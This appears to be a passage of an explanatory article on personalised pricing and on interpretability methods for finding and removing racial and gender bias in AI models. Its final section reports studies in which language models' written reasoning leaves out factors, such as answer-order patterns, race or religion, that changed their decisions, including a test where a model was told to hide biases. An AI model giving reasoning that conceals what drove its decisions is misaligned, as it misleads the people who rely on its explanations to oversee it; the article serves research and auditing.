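The best-known grocery test examined Instacart, an American delivery service. For *Same Cart, Different Price* (2025), Groundwork Collaborative, Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union had 437 volunteers check the same items from the same shops at the same time. Nearly three-quarters of the items had more than one price, and the highest price for some items was 23% above the lowest. Instacart said it assigned the prices at random and did not use personal data. It ended the price tests in December 2025.

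The experiment showed that people paid different prices for the same groceries, but not that the price depended on who they were. If Instacart assigned prices at random, every group would pay the same on average, although a company could use the results to learn how much it can charge.

An audit study could test for a group difference directly by comparing the prices shown at the same moment to customer accounts with Black-sounding and white-sounding names. Researchers would also need pairs of identical accounts to measure how much prices vary by chance. If prices for the same item often differ by 10% between identical accounts, a few pairs of names would not be enough to establish a group difference.

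### Who gains from personal prices?

One economic argument for charging people different prices is that a single price can exclude those who can't afford it. Suppose an item costs a shop $20. Twelve customers would pay up to $100 for it and eight poorer customers would pay up to $60. If the shop must charge everyone the same price, it earns 12 × $80 = $960 at $100 but only 20 × $40 = $800 at $60, so it charges $100 and the eight poorer customers go without. If it can charge those eight $60 and the others $100, the eight get the item, nobody pays more than before and the shop earns $1,280.

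The result changes if only eight customers would pay $100 and twelve would pay $60. The best single price is then $60, which earns a profit of $800, compared with $640 at $100. With personal prices, the eight would pay $100 instead of $60, and only the shop would gain. Seim and Sinkinson make the same point about Staples. Its lower prices may have brought in extra buyers, while its higher prices only moved money from customers to the company.

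In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra tested personalized prices at ZipRecruiter, a recruitment website that charges employers to advertise jobs. These prices raised expected profits by 19% over the best single price. More than 60% of customers gained, but customers as a whole lost, because those who faced higher prices lost more than the others saved. The customers were businesses, so the study can't show which racial groups would gain or lose in a supermarket. If poorer households have fewer shops to choose from, as in the Staples case, they could be among those who pay more.

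### Disclosure or a ban?

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began studying personalised pricing in 2024 and ordered eight companies that supply pricing tools or advice to hand over information (Alston & Bird, 2026). In January 2025 its staff published early findings that the companies they had reviewed served at least 250 clients, and that their tools could use details such as a customer's location or mouse movements. The staff gave hypothetical examples, such as a shop that shows new parents more expensive baby thermometers. They did not report how often customers paid more or which groups those customers belonged to.

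Since November 2025, New York has required businesses that use personal data to set a price by algorithm to display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". Each violation can cost up to $1,000. The law exempts insurers and many financial companies, so it does not cover the car premiums and mortgage rates for which researchers have the best cost data.

On August 19, 2026, the FTC proposed a national policy that also relies on disclosure. A business that personalises a price should disclose this and explain the basis if customers would reasonably expect the price not to depend on their personal data, according to Baker McKenzie's *FTC proposes enforcement framework for personalized pricing* (2026). The FTC would treat violations as unfair or deceptive practices under existing law. DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding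 personalized pricing* (2026) reports that the commissioners approved the proposal 2–0 and took comments until September 25. In the proposal, the FTC acknowledges that Congress has not given it the power to ban personalised pricing in all circumstances, according to InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone* (2026).

Even so, two civil rights groups, the National Fair Housing Alliance and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, led 27 organisations in asking the FTC to ban surveillance pricing (Smith, 2026, *National Fair Housing Alliance and The Leadership Conference Lead Coalition*). The Center for American Progress (2026), in *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing*, recommends a middle course of limiting harmful uses of personal data and giving customers more control over how sellers use it.

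A ban on using personal data would stop some discounts along with the higher prices. If it covered only individual data, it might leave regional prices like the Princeton Review's in place. A customer who reads New York's disclosure notice still can't tell whether the price is higher or lower than other people's, or whether one group usually pays more. To compare groups, a regulator would need records of prices and costs, and customers' race or a reliable estimate of it, which most shops don't collect.

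## What can interpretability reveal about a model's bias?

Comparing prices or job recommendations can show that two groups get different results, but not which information produced the difference. Researchers use interpretability methods to identify that information. Some methods only detect whether a model contains information about race or sex. With others, researchers change that information and measure how the output changes, which is much better evidence that the model uses it.

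### Changing a model's inputs

The easiest models to test work on tables of data, with one column for each input. Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, measure an input's influence by replacing each person's value with that of someone drawn at random:

influence = result with the real data − result with the input randomised

One of their examples is a program that hires for a moving company and receives each applicant's sex and ability to lift heavy weights. Suppose half the applicants are women, 20% of the women and 60% of the men can lift the weights, and the program hires everyone who can.

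| Randomised input | Women hired | Men hired | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| Sex | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| Lifting ability | 40% | 40% | 0 points |

Lifting ability accounts for the entire 40-point gap, and sex has no influence on it. Correlations would not reveal this, because sex and lifting ability are both correlated with who gets hired. The difference matters legally because an employer may be able to justify a strength requirement for this job but not a preference for men.

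The researchers also trained classifiers on US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. When they removed sex from the inputs of one classifier, the correlation between sex and the predictions barely changed, from 0.218 to 0.215. Randomising sex had changed 3.6% of the predictions before the removal, but it changed none afterwards because sex was no longer an input.

A model can be biased even when sex has no influence on its predictions as an input, because other inputs can act as proxies for it. In a census classifier that received sex as an input, randomising marital status narrowed the gap between men and women by about 9 percentage points, while randomising sex narrowed it by about 7. A variable correlated with a protected trait can also make a gap smaller. In another classifier, which predicted whether people had been arrested, drug history was correlated with race,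 but randomising it widened the racial gap by about 8 points. Deleting every variable correlated with race could therefore have made the predictions less equal.

Some inputs matter only in combination. Suppose a lender approves only applicants who are older and have a high income. Changing only the age or only the income of a young applicant with a low income would still lead to a refusal. Datta and colleagues therefore also replace several inputs together, taking the new values from one randomly chosen person so that the combination is realistic. If a quarter of applicants are older and have a high income, replacing age and income together gives the young applicant a 25% chance of approval.

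The researchers divide that influence between the two inputs using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages what each input adds over every possible order of replacement. Replacing age adds nothing if it comes first and 25 points if it comes second, so age and income each get 12.5 points. For more than half of the 19,537 people the researchers checked in the census data, changing any single input alone also left the prediction unchanged.

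The same calculation can explain a decision about one person. A classifier predicted that a 23-year-old man from Vietnam had a low income, even though he had reported more than $14,000 in capital gains. Marital status, family relationship and education influenced that prediction most, though he might have suspected his ethnicity. The arrest classifier predicted an arrest for a Black man even though he had no history of drug use or smoking, and race, age and sex influenced that prediction most.

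These were demonstration models that no bank or police force used. Measuring influence also requires running the model on invented people, which a rejected applicant usually can't do. Some of those people may be impossible, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of experience, and the model's outputs for them may be weak evidence of how it handles real cases.

### Rules that people can read

Influence measures work best when an auditor already knows which inputs to test. If the model is readable, an auditor can also find a suspicious rule that nobody thought to look for. In the earlier example of two segregated districts, the firm's model amounts to a single rule that invites applicants from North and rejects those from South, and anyone who knows the area can see the problem by reading it.

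Most commercial models are too complicated to read this way. In a presentation on auditing, Friedler (2023) suggests training a simpler, readable model to reproduce the complicated one's outputs. Suppose an auditor does this for a résumé screener and finds that one rule, rejecting anyone with an employment gap of more than a year, matches 95% of its decisions. The rule could disadvantage women who have taken time off to care for children.

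The readable model only imitates the original screener, as Friedler warns. The original might respond to something correlated with career gaps, such as the number of past employers. The auditor should therefore change only the gap on a set of résumés and see whether the original screener's decisions change. This tests for direct influence, which Friedler distinguishes from indirect influence. To test for indirect influence, an auditor removes a trait and the information about it in other inputs, then measures how much worse the model performs.

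*Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) adds a repair step to the earlier method of searching a program's code for proxies. When someone judges a proxy unacceptable, the procedure changes the calculation that produces it and searches again.

### Testing whether a concept matters to an image model

Changing one pixel in an image model's input reveals nothing about sex or race. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that lets an auditor define a concept with example pictures instead. To test whether the concept "female" affects the label "apron", the auditor collects pictures of women and a set of random pictures, and runs both through the model. At a chosen layer, or stage of the calculation, the model represents each picture as a list of numbers called activations. The auditor trains a simple classifier to separate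 the two sets of activations. The classifier gives a direction from the activations of the random pictures towards those of the pictures of women, and this direction represents the concept.

Next, the auditor calculates what would happen to the "apron" score of each apron picture if its activations moved slightly in that direction:

sensitivity = (rate at which the score changes with each activation) · (concept direction)

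Suppose there are only two activations. The score for "apron" rises by 2 for each unit of the first and falls by 1 for each unit of the second, and the concept direction for "female" is (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so moving towards "female" makes the label "apron" more likely. The final result is the share of apron pictures with a positive sensitivity, so if 80 out of 100 are positive, it is 0.8.

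Any set of pictures produces a direction, even if the pictures have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the process, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discard concepts whose results do not differ consistently from 0.5.

Researchers tested GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two image classifiers widely used at the time. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the label "apron", and one racial group was relevant to "ping-pong ball", although nobody had trained the models to label sex or race. The influence of race was strongest near the final prediction, while the influence of simple textures such as stripes appeared in earlier layers.

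To check the method against a known answer, the researchers trained four models on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them. In some training sets, many of the captions were wrong. Removing the captions from test pictures showed how much each model had relied on them, and the concept test gave closely matching results. The researchers also showed 50 people saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's answer. Using the maps, people correctly judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. They were about as likely to feel very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

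A positive result means that the model's score responds to a direction inside it, but that direction may represent more than the intended concept. When the researchers sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" direction, the closest ones showed pinstripes. A direction derived from pictures of women could also represent long hair or kitchens, so the choice of example pictures affects what the test measures.

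### Neurons that respond to both pictures and words

An auditor can also start with the model's parts and find out what activates them. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, did this for CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with text. For each neuron they examined, a unit that computes one internal number, they looked at the pictures that activated it most and generated artificial pictures that would activate it even more.

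Some neurons responded to an idea in several forms. One responded to a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Others combined ideas in offensive ways. OpenAI's research summary *Multimodal neurons* describes a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism and an "immigration" neuron that responded to Latin America. Another responded to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. Other software had already caused a scandal by making the same association when it mislabelled photographs.

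Finding what activates a neuron does not show how the neuron affects the model's answers. A neuron could respond to two things that later parts of the model distinguish. The researchers had stronger evidence that a neuron related to finance affected CLIP's answers. It responded to piggy banks and to the text "$$$", and adding that text to a picture of a dog could make CLIP label the dog a piggy bank. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports that changing similar neurons in another kind of model removed concepts from its picture captions.

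A single neuron often has a narrow effect. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* traces how neurons affect CLIP's output through later parts of the model, and finds that each has a significant effect on fewer than 2% of pictures. Searching individual neurons can also miss information that a model has learned. CLIP could often recognise photographs taken in San Francisco, but OpenAI found no neuron for the city and concluded that the information was probably spread across many. Failing to find a neuron for a stereotype is therefore weak evidence that the model has not learned it.

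### Why finding gender inside a model is not enough

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a person's gender, from a language model's activations. If it can predict gender on new examples, the activations contain information about gender, which may be spread across many neurons.

The model may still not use that information for the decision in question. Suppose it represents each job applicant with two numbers, one for gender and one for years of experience, and calculates

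score = 0 × gender + 2 × experience

A probe could predict gender perfectly from these numbers even if gender never affects the score. The model might use the information for something else, such as choosing between "she" and "he" in a summary of the application.

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes two further problems with probes. It can be hard to distinguish what the model learned from what the probe learned during its own training. Earlier research also found that classifiers trained to detect bias in a model's activations relied on accidental patterns in their training data and failed on new text. A probe can show researchers where to look, but they have to change the activations to learn whether those activations affect the model's output.

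### Tracing a stereotype through GPT-2

Vig and colleagues changed single words in prompts to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% as the next word and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changed the probabilities to 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1, which is more than 90 times as large.

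To find out which parts of the model carried this effect, the researchers kept the word "nurse" but gave one part the activation it would have had for "man". They then calculated

indirect effect = (ratio for "nurse" with the replaced activation) / (ordinary ratio for "nurse") − 1

If replacing one neuron's activation raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.42, its indirect effect would be 2. The researchers also did the opposite, changing the word while holding the activation of that part of the model fixed, to measure how much of the effect went through the rest of the model. They used 2,873 sentences about 169 occupations. The neurons with the largest effects were in the first stages of the model, where it represents individual words.

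These sentences do not isolate stereotypes. A model that gave "he" and "she" equal probabilities after "nurse" should still give "he" a higher probability after "man". If the ratio of "he" to "she" were 1 after "nurse" and 13.1 after "man", an unbiased model would have a total effect of 12.1. The experiment with occupations therefore locates information about gender in general, some of which the model needs in order to use pronouns correctly.

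A different experiment measured stereotypes more directly, using sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The sentence could continue with "was caring", which would describe the nurse, or "was screaming", which would describe the farmer. Changing "she" to "he" should not affect the choice unless the model associates the two jobs with different genders. The researchers changed attention heads, the parts of the model that control how much each word draws on earlier words. In the small version of GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them. Most of the important heads were in the middle layers. One of them linked the pronoun to the person who fitted the stereotype, and another linked it to the other person.

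A version of the model with random numbers instead of trained ones showed little effect, so the bias came from training. The effect was about four times as large in the biggest version of GPT-2 as in the small one. These experiments support a causal claim about particular parts of the models tested, but they don't show that a newer model would handle gender in the same place.

### Splitting activity into readable features

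Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so it is hard to tell what removing one would do. A sparse autoencoder is a second model that splits the first model's activations into patterns, called features, that are easier for people to interpret. For a list of activations x, it calculates

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

Each v is the direction of one feature, each f is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct x accurately while keeping almost all the f values at zero. The activations for a word in a biography might be 3 times an "academic career" feature plus 2 times a "female name" feature, with thousands of other features inactive. People identify what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most and checking which words it makes more likely.

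In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used this method to remove gender from a classifier that sorted biographies into professors and nurses. They deliberately trained the classifier only on male professors and female nurses, so it could classify every training example correctly from gender alone.

The classifier used activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The researchers estimated how much each feature contributed to its accuracy and found 67 that mattered. They read examples for all 67, judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession and set those to zero. Many of the 55 concerned gender, such as features that promoted words associated with women. The table shows results on a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

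| Version of the classifier | Profession correct | Answer matches gender | Profession correct, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained on the same biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

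The middle column would be 50% for a classifier that ignored gender. The last column covers whichever of the four groups the classifier handled worst. Removing the features brought the classifier close to one trained on balanced data, although the researchers used no biographies of female professors or male nurses to make the correction. Removing neurons instead worked less well, even though the researchers used the balanced data to choose which ones to remove. Most of the important neurons were too hard to interpret for anyone to choose them by reading examples.

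Marks and colleagues argue that the method can remove an unwanted signal that nobody had identified in advance. Their experiment only partly tests this, because they built the gender bias into the training data themselves. An auditor who did not expect a problem might interpret some features differently. The experiment also covered only two professions and used a language model with 70 million adjustable numbers, far fewer than today's chatbots have.

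Researchers also favoured features over neurons because fewer were needed to explain a model's behaviour. In a separate grammar task, fewer than 100 features and leftover errors explained most of the model's behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues, however, that small sets of ordinary neurons can be enough. If so, researchers could trace a bias without first training an autoencoder, though they would still need to work out what the neurons represent.

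### Why alignment training can strengthen an association

Interpretability may also help to explain why chatbots reject racist statements but still make biased associations. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, compared versions of Meta's Llama 3 before and after alignment training. They used 9,232 prompts that either asked directly whether the model agreed with a racial stereotype or had it pair "black" and "white" with other words. These were the results for the version with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers):

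| Measure | Before alignment | After alignment | No bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with stereotypes about "black" | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| "Black" paired with negative words, guilt or weapons | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

The researchers suspected that the aligned model treated "black" and "white" as colours in the pairing task, so its training against racism had no effect there. To test this, they copied the activations for those words from the pairing prompts into a new prompt, which asked whether a blank referred to race or colour. They used the smaller Llama 3 8B for this experiment, and calculated

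race-blind score = change in the probability of "colour" − change in the probability of "race"

A positive score means the activations pushed the answer towards colour, and a negative score means they pushed it towards race. The aligned model scored 0.19, the same as when the prompt explicitly mentioned colour. The version without alignment training scored −0.02, which is close to neutral. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced "black" and "white", the aligned model scored −0.35, so it could represent race but did so less when the context was ambiguous.

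To test whether this difference affected the aligned 8B model's answers, the researchers replaced its activations for "black" and "white" with activations from the phrase "Race: black and white". This reduced the share of stereotypical pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. They also trained the model on 431 ambiguous uses of the two words, each with an answer that treated them as race, which reduced the share to 42.4%. Changes to the early layers reduced it most. Making the model represent race more strongly reduced the measured bias, which is better evidence for the proposed explanation than the race-blind scores alone.

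As in the earlier word association test, the pairings may reflect the way English speakers use colour words rather than racial bias. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. When names replaced the colour words, the aligned 70B model made stereotypical pairings 38.5% of the time, below the neutral 50%. Alignment training may therefore have strengthened an association with the word "black" without making the model more biased against Black people.

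The results also come from models that behave differently. The aligned 8B model gave biased answers to 61.1% of the direct questions, and the 70B model did so for 8.1%. The contrast between fair statements and biased associations was therefore clearest in the 70B model, but the experiments on race-blind scores and repairs used the 8B model.

### Editing race and gender out of hiring decisions

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) also tested whether changing a model's activations could reduce the hiring bias that realistic prompts had brought out. Although every prompt told the models not to discriminate, adding Meta's name, location and a description of its culture raised Mistral Small 24B's racial gap in interview rates from 2 to 11 percentage points, in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5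 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they could answer only yes or no.

Meta's description contained phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, but the gaps were of similar size after the researchers deleted those phrases. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but they returned when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer who tested one prompt could easily miss a bias that appears with another.

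The written reasoning did not reveal the bias either. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the indication of race or gender changed. Its reasoning contained only ordinary comments about qualifications and never mentioned race or gender.

To edit the models, the researchers first ran them on artificial examples with names or other signs of race and gender. For race, they averaged the activations for each group, and the difference between the two averages gave a direction. They also calculated the midpoint between the groups along that direction. While the model read a résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoint:

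v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v is the original list of activations, u is the race direction with a length of 1, and b is the midpoint. If the average for white candidates is 3 and the average for Black candidates is 1, b is 2. Résumés at 2.8 and 1.1 would both move to 2. The rest of the activations stay the same. The researchers did the same for gender, in every layer and for every word.

In tests on four open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, the edit usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 percentage point and always to less than 2.5. The directions came from artificial examples but also worked on real résumés, which suggests that the models represent race similarly in both.

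The edit even reduced bias when the résumés had no names. Instead, the researchers had added membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, or a mostly white university, such as Emory. The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. An edit based on race in unrelated examples removed most of this preference, which is good evidence that the models inferred race from the college. The preference alone does not prove this, because colleges differ in prestige as well as in their students' race.

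Karvonen and Marks reduced bias by weakening information about race, while Sun and colleagues reduced it by strengthening that information. The two results are compatible because the models used the information differently. In the word task, recognising race seems to have triggered what the model had learned from training against stereotypes. In the hiring task, information about race affected who got an interview, despite the instructions not to discriminate. Engineers therefore need to test how a model uses information in a given task before deciding whether to remove it.

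The researchers could not edit GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini because the companies that make them don't release the models' internal numbers. These models showed bias when given realistic prompts, but the companies would have to test whether the same edit removes it.

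## What can interpretability not reveal?

An edited model can pass the test that guided the edit and still contain the same bias in another form. Researchers found this in word embeddings after an early attempt to make them neutral.

### Removing the gender direction

In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to remove gender from words that should be neutral, such as "nurse". They had already found a gender direction, so they subtracted the part of each word's vector that lay along it and rescaled the rest:

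w′ = (w − (w · g)g) / |w − (w · g)g|

Here w is the word's vector and g is the gender direction, scaled to length 1. They also adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word like "babysit" was equally close to both.

Suppose a toy embedding has three numbers per word, and the first represents gender, with positive values towards "she". "Nurse" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), "receptionist" is (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) and "captain" is (−0.6, 0, 0.8). The cosine similarity of "nurse" is 0.87 with "receptionist" and −0.36 with "captain". The correction sets the first number to zero and rescales each vector to length 1, which gives (0, 1, 0), (0, 0.8, 0.6) and (0, 0, 1). The similarities become 0.80 and 0. "Nurse" no longer has a gender component, but it is still much closer to "receptionist" than to "captain".

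Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found the same thing in the real embedding. They labelled each neutral word by the gender it had leaned towards before the correction, then tried to recover that label from the corrected vectors:

| Test | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Words that fall into the right one of two clusters | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Words that a classifier labels correctly | 98.3% | 88.9% |
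| Correlation between a profession's original leaning and its number of male-leaning neighbours | 0.75 | 0.61 |

Another team had trained a version of GloVe to store gender in a single number that users could delete, but the classifier still labelled 96.5% of its words correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The clusters and the classifier used only the words with the strongest gender leanings, so gender may be harder to recover from ordinary words. Some of the similarity that remains between words also comes from subject matter, since "nurse" and "caregiver" would be neighbours even in a society without gender stereotypes. A résumé screener could still use those neighbours to favour one sex. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction can be used to measure a word's association with gender, and that removing it mostly hides the association.

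### What exact erasure guarantees

Later methods, such as *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), use labelled examples to work out exactly what to remove. A linear classifier multiplies each number in an embedding by a weight and adds up the results, so if the embeddings of women and men have the same average, their average scores are also the same. The paper proves that a linear classifier then cannot predict gender with a lower expected penalty for errors than a constant guess. It also proves that this is true only when the embeddings of the two groups have the same average.

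Their method, LEACE, makes the averages equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here x is an embedding and μ is the average embedding. W rescales the numbers so they vary equally and are uncorrelated, P selects the part correlated with gender, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling.

Belrose and colleagues applied this to short biographies, using embeddings from BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Afterwards, a linear classifier could not predict gender better than chance. Accuracy at predicting people's professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between how often the classifier recognised women and men in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers retrained the profession classifier on the edited embeddings, the gap rose again to 0.158. The guarantee covers the average scores of all women and all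 men, but not whether a classifier is equally accurate for female and male surgeons.

LEACE's guarantee also doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers. Suppose an embedding has one number per person. Half the women are at −2, the other half at 2, and all the men at 0. Both groups average 0, so LEACE would change nothing, and a linear classifier trained in the usual way would give everyone the same score. But a nonlinear rule that labels everyone far from 0 as a woman would classify everyone correctly.

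He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, erased attributes such as high cheekbones, which stood in for sensitive traits, from four image models' embeddings of faces. To test how much information remained, they measured how often a classifier ranked a random face with the attribute above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. A linear classifier scored exactly 0.5 on the data used for the erasure. On new faces, linear classifiers scored about 0.54 to 0.55, but small neural networks scored 0.86 to 0.90. An auditor who tested only a linear classifier, especially on the original data, could wrongly conclude that the attribute was gone.

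### When the trait and the task are correlated

Erasure is harder when the trait is correlated with what the model should predict. Suppose 80% of the women and 20% of the men in a set of biographies are nurses, and the rest are professors. A perfect score would be 1 for every nurse and 0 for every professor, so it would average 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men. Linear erasure requires equal averages. One way to get them is to lower every woman's score by 0.3 and raise every man's by 0.3:

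| Group | Nurses | Professors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Men | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

After the erasure, anyone who knows a person's profession can infer their gender from the score. The professions are also harder to tell apart, because the gap between a female nurse and a male professor has shrunk from 1 to 0.4. He and colleagues prove that if the trait and the task are correlated, linearly erasing the trait across the whole population either destroys the linear signal for the task or leaves linear traces of the trait among people in the same category.

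Researchers took embeddings of hospital X-rays meant for detecting a collapsed lung and erased information about whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. A linear classifier's ranking score for detecting collapsed lungs fell from 0.91 to 0.73. Among images with the same diagnosis, other classifiers could still detect the tube with a score of 0.77. When the researchers removed only the differences within each diagnosis, they avoided about three-quarters of the damage to the diagnostic classifier, but the tube was just as easy to detect.

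Stronger methods can remove non-linear traces too. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) describes a method that reshapes embeddings in small steps until non-linear classifiers do no better than always guessing the larger group. In the main comparisons, on gender in biographies and race in tweets, classifiers still beat that baseline by 8 to 14 percentage points after the best earlier methods were applied. The new method usually reduced accuracy on the main task somewhat, though less with embeddings from newer language models than with BERT's. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that complete erasure is possible only under certain conditions and that it limits how much other information can survive.

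An easy test can also make an edit look better than it is. Marks and colleagues tested their removal of gender-related features on the task of sorting professors from nurses. A forum post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, argues that this task was too simple to validate the removal, because features tied to particular words were enough. Gender that shows only in the subject or style of a biography could be harder to remove.

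### When race has zero weight

An audit of a model's inputs can miss a bias that reaches the decision through correlated variables. The Shapley value, which divides a prediction among a model's inputs, has two common versions that treat correlation differently. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) calls them interventional and observational.

Suppose a firm invites every applicant from the North district and none from South. 80% of group A live in North, 80% of group B live in South, and the firm invites half of all applicants. An applicant from group A who lives in North has a 100% chance of being invited, which is 50 percentage points above average. The two versions divide those 50 points between group and district.

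The interventional version replaces inputs with a random person's values, as Datta and colleagues did. Changing the applicant's group has no effect, so group gets 0 points and district gets all 50.

The observational version measures how much each fact changes what we expect the model to do. If we first learn that the applicant belongs to group A, the expected chance rises from 50% to 80%, and learning the district adds the other 20 points. If we learn the district first, it adds all 50 points and the group adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives

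group = (30 + 0) / 2 = 15 points

district = (20 + 50) / 2 = 35 points

Both calculations use the same model and the same applicant. A report that assigns 0 points to group membership correctly describes how the program works, but the program still invites 80% of group A and 20% of group B. A report that assigns it 15 points reveals the correlation, but someone could mistake that for proof that the firm told the program which group each person belonged to. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that when two inputs are perfectly correlated, the two versions of the Shapley value can differ by any factor, so a value means little unless the auditor names the version.

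Chen and colleagues recommend choosing the version that suits the question. A rejected borrower who wants to know what to change needs the interventional version. In a test on real loan data, changing the inputs it ranked highest lowered the predicted risk of default much faster than changing those the observational version ranked highest. The observational version can help an auditor find hidden reliance on a trait that the model never received, though they note that a simple check of correlations can do this too.

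An auditor can also miss influence that is spread across many variables. Suppose the firm replaces the district with ten variables that each carry a little of the same information. If the 50 points are divided equally among them, each gets only 5, and an auditor looking for one powerful proxy will not find it. Randomising all ten together would reveal their combined influence, but the auditor would first have to suspect that they carry the same information.

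Rankings of correlated variables can also be unstable. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give the example of a credit model in which income and the debt-to-income ratio are correlated. Each time the lender retrains the model, random choices during training can change which of the two ranks as more important. The researchers found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also gave a computer-checked proof that, when variables are correlated, no ranking can accurately describe each model, stay the same after retraining and put every variable in order. They recommend averaging the results of 25 or more models and reporting ties. The average gives a stable account of what such models tend to use, but it may not describe the one model the lender used to judge a borrower.

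### Reasons that leave out the cause

Many language models write out their reasoning, but it can omit what influenced their answers. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 examples of multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often, even when it was wrong, but their written reasoning rarely mentioned the pattern. They also gave stereotyped answers to questions about people and justified those answers on other grounds. Both models are out of date, but studies of later ones have found similar omissions.

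*Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five language models. Bias in the models' reasoning had a correlation of less than 0.6 with bias in their answers, so it accounted for less than 36% of the variation. A reviewer who looked for prejudiced reasoning would miss many prejudiced answers.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, searched for such omissions automatically in seven models from 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models decided whom to interview, which loans to approve and which students to admit. A separate language model read some of the applications and suggested factors that might matter, such as religion or a formal writing style. The researchers made two versions of each application, meant to differ only in that factor. They counted a factor as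 an unmentioned bias if it changed significantly more decisions in one direction than the other and the model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

In one test, one sentence about religion changed some of Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 90 extra approvals in 2,500 applications. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. In a pair of applications with the same finances, it treated the debts as a decisive problem in one and as acceptable in the other.

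All the unmentioned gender biases in the study favoured women, and all the racial and ethnic ones favoured minorities. In hiring, most of these biases were between 3 and 5 percentage points. The search also found factors that an auditor might not think to test, such as a preference for formal writing in loan applications.

To check the method, the researchers told one model to follow particular biases and hide them. The search detected 85% of these hidden biases and always identified their direction. It is less reliable when a change to a file also alters something else. The researchers discarded 42% of the suggested factors for this reason, but some flawed ones may have remained.

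Omissions are more common in some models than in others. For one factor related to race, Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned race in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But Grok sometimes mentioned an applicant's background only to call it irrelevant. The researchers' software often counted such disclaimers as citing the factor, so it could have missed a bias that persisted despite them.

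Reading a model's reasoning is still worthwhile, because the models cited many other factors that affected their decisions. A model that omits a factor is not necessarily concealing it deliberately, since it may produce a plausible justification without representing the cause in words. Changing the input and observing the decision avoids this problem, but it can test only the factors that a person or another model proposes.

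### Misleading explanations and side effects

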